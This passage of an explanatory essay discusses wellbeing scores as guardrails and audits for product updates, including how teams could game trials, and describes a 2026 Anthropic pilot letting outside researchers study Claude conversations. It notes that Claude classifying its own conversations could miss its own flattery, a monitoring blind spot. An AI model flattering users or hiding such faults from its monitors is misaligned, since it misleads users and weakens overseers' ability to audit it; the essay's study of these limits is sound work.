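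Wellbeing can serve as a guardrail even if the measure is too crude to identify the best version of a product. Suppose a company blocks any update that appears to lower life satisfaction by more than 0.05 points in a trial. If an update truly lowers it by 0.1 points, the company will block it more than 99% of the time with 25,000 people per group, but only 81% of the time with 2,500. With the smaller groups, it will also block 19% of updates that have no effect.

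Teams can exploit that weakness by repeating the test. If they can test the same harmful update five times and launch it after any pass, it has a 65% chance of getting through the smaller trial. The company should count every attempt. It should also compare the current product with a version from a year earlier, because ten updates that each lowered satisfaction by 0.03 points would mostly pass but together would lower it by 0.3 points.

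A guardrail gives teams no reward for raising the score once an update has passed, so it creates less pressure to game the score than a target does. But it will miss any harm that users don't report. If an update makes people's lives 0.1 points worse and also leads them to rate the same quality of life 0.1 points higher, the score will not move. Tests of skills or reports from friends could catch some of these cases.

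Periodic outside audits can tolerate more error in a wellbeing measure because auditors don't have to act on a score automatically. If a score looks odd, they can interview users or repeat the survey. The company also has less chance to game an audit if it doesn't know the questions or the date. That advantage will shrink if the results begin to affect the company's reputation, as universities' behaviour over the National Student Survey suggests. Audits are also slow. If an update lowers the life satisfaction of 10 million users by 0.1 points and auditors discover this a year later, users will already have lost a million WELLBYs.

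### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

In spring 2026 Anthropic tested part of what an outside audit would need by letting a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and the testing organisation METR study how people use Claude. Each group designed its own study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic (2026) says it could review their work only to protect users' privacy and its own confidential information, to avoid helping people break its usage rules, and to check accuracy.

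The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. The Oxford group came closest to studying wellbeing. In its early results, people tended to be more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. Claude's warmth may have cheered them up, or Claude may have responded warmly to people who were already cheerful. Either way, the results don't show how people felt the next day.

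The researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and a privacy-protecting tool grouped the answers into categories. A badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody could read the conversations to check. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside researchers could not because every new set of results needed a privacy review. They practised on a public collection of chatbot conversations. It contains more casual and creative use than Claude usually gets, so some questions that worked there produced misleading categories in the real study.

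Using Claude to classify its own conversations could also hide a fault. If Claude doesn't recognise flattery when writing a reply, it may also miss it when classifying the conversation. In each study, Anthropic also altered or removed categories that described how people evaded its safeguards. The changes affected less than 5% of the data, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed and why.

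The pilot gave outsiders more independence than they have when a company publishes only its own analysis, and Anthropic released the combined results for others to study. But Anthropic still chose the partners and controlled the data. It found the process slow and expensive, and has not decided how far to expand it. To audit wellbeing, auditors would also need to survey users and former users directly, compare randomly assigned versions of the product, and have a right to return the following year even if the company disliked their first report.
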